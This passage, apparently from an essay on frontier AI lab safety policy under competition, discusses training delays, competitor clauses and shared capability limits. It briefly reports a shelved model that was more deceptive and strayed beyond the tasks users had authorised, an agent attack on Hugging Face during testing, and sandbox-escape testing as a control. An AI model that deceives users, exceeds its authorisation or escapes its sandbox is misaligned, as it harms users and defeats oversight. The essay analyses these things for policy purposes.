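At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. He said the company needed the time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and related projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

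So a company without a binding commitment still chose to wait, which supports Karnofsky's view that flexibility doesn't have to mean doing nothing. The wait was also much shorter than the years he thought the old requirements might take. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company warned investors that safety measures might slow it down against competitors and affect its revenue.

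Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and was using its computers for the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if the public claim were false, an employee would probably speak out. The transfer of staff is harder to explain as part of the normal cycle.

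Anthropic also said it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. If it takes six more generations of models to reach the dangerous point, as Häggström optimistically assumes, the waits add up to 12 weeks. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait.

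Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters (cited in Parekh, 2026, *AI*). The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 roughly indicates how much more caution Anthropic would accept if its rivals had to do the same than it thinks it can manage alone. This suggests that most of the gap comes from competition, not from a belief that the longer wait is useless.

Parekh adds that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors didn't seem to mind. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but a company that says investors would punish any delay should be able to explain the rise.

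### Competitor clauses at other companies

Other developers have clauses that let them respond to less careful rivals. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

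The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are less specific. They present their safeguards partly as recommendations for the whole industry and warn that the company's adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

OpenAI's clause has the clearest trigger because a release is a public event, so a company can't use the clause merely because it suspects that a rival is about to be careless. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also prevents two companies from taking turns undercutting each other. But this requirement lets the least careful developer set the minimum for everyone else. If that developer's safeguard stops 50% of dangerous requests, another company could lower its own from 99.9% to 60% and still be more protective.

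The condition about overall risk should rule that out, provided the company applies it honestly. Suppose both companies have the same number of users and attackers pick whichever model is easier to misuse. If the rival's safeguard is 50% reliable, lowering the company's own to 60% may add little risk from determined attackers, who would use the rival's model anyway. But it could add a lot of risk from people who use only the product they already pay for, and from the model's own mistakes, which don't depend on what a rival has released. A rival's weak safeguards against one hazard therefore don't justify lowering safeguards against another.

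Anthropic's appendix, by contrast, describes when the company will be stricter because of its competitors. Otherwise, its ordinary plans stay in place. This gives a careless rival less influence over what Anthropic does, but only because Anthropic has already removed its most demanding safeguards from what it promises to do alone.

### When OpenAI waited

AI companies sometimes hold back a model over safety concerns even when they face competition, as OpenAI did in 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says that the company cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

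The company also had a commercial reason to hold back the model, because customers don't want an agent that deceives them. So the case is better evidence that companies will delay a release over faults that customers notice than over the risk of a rare disaster. But it does show that a leading developer can cancel a release and put out a better model within weeks, so a short delay may reduce a developer's lead less than people fear.

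The Hugging Face attack happened during OpenAI's own tests, before any release, and harmed an outside company. A developer therefore can't assume that skipping a safeguard is harmless until its product reaches the public. Skipping the same safeguard also becomes more dangerous as models improve. Amodei worries that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's computing power and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A developer that goes without a check on agents' internet access needs to test that decision again with each new model.

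### Shared limits on capability

A limit that applies to everyone is the surest way to make *q* zero. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set the limits.

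Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that relying on it would push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error and could get much better at hacking without getting better at predicting text.

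If Kaplan is right, companies facing a limit on perplexity alone would race to improve something else. Suppose two companies stop at the same perplexity and then compete on reinforcement learning. Each still gets an advantage by skipping safeguards, so *q* is no longer zero, and regulators may believe the race is over when it isn't. A limit based on several measures would be harder to get around but also harder to agree on.

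The exchange still matters for the first premise because two of the main competitors have now publicly said they want a common limit, though they disagree about how to measure it. Neither can easily keep claiming that the other would refuse to discuss one. But neither has made a binding commitment, and developers who took no part in the exchange could still overtake them.

### Dropping a step openly or silently

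Companies also drop safety steps for good reasons. If a third review of routine code finds almost nothing, the reviewers should move to more useful work, whether or not the company has rivals. A company needs the competitive argument only to justify dropping steps that would be worth keeping if it had no rivals. Citing competition to defend cancelling a useless step makes the decision sound harder than it was, and a company that calls a valuable step useless is hiding its real reason for dropping it.

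Suppose a company with a 99.9% filter cancels the 25-week upgrade. It publishes the decision, its estimate that canceling adds 0.005 points of risk, and its plan to use the time to build a cheaper check. Outsiders can then dispute the estimate. If they find the check misses the same requests as the filter, the company can reverse the decision.

Suppose another company quietly stops testing whether its agents can escape from their sandbox. The monitoring team assumes that somebody still runs those tests, so it looks for other problems. The board approves a release based on an old description of the safeguards. If the sandbox was the only thing stopping half the cases of a 10% hazard, the company has added five percentage points of risk, and nobody who might object knows about it.

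Anthropic's policy encourages the first kind of decision. The company must publish each change to the policy, report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, and say where it has removed information from a public risk report. At least 200 employees can read the full version. These rules make it harder to drop something important without anyone noticing, though they don't guarantee a good decision.

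Announcing that a company has stopped checking for a certain attack would help attackers, and rivals may treat the announcement as permission to stop as well. In such cases the company could tell its board and outside evaluators the details and publish only that it has made a change. If it isn't willing to tell even them, it probably doesn't expect its estimates of *q*, *g* and *d* to hold up under review by someone with nothing to gain from the release.
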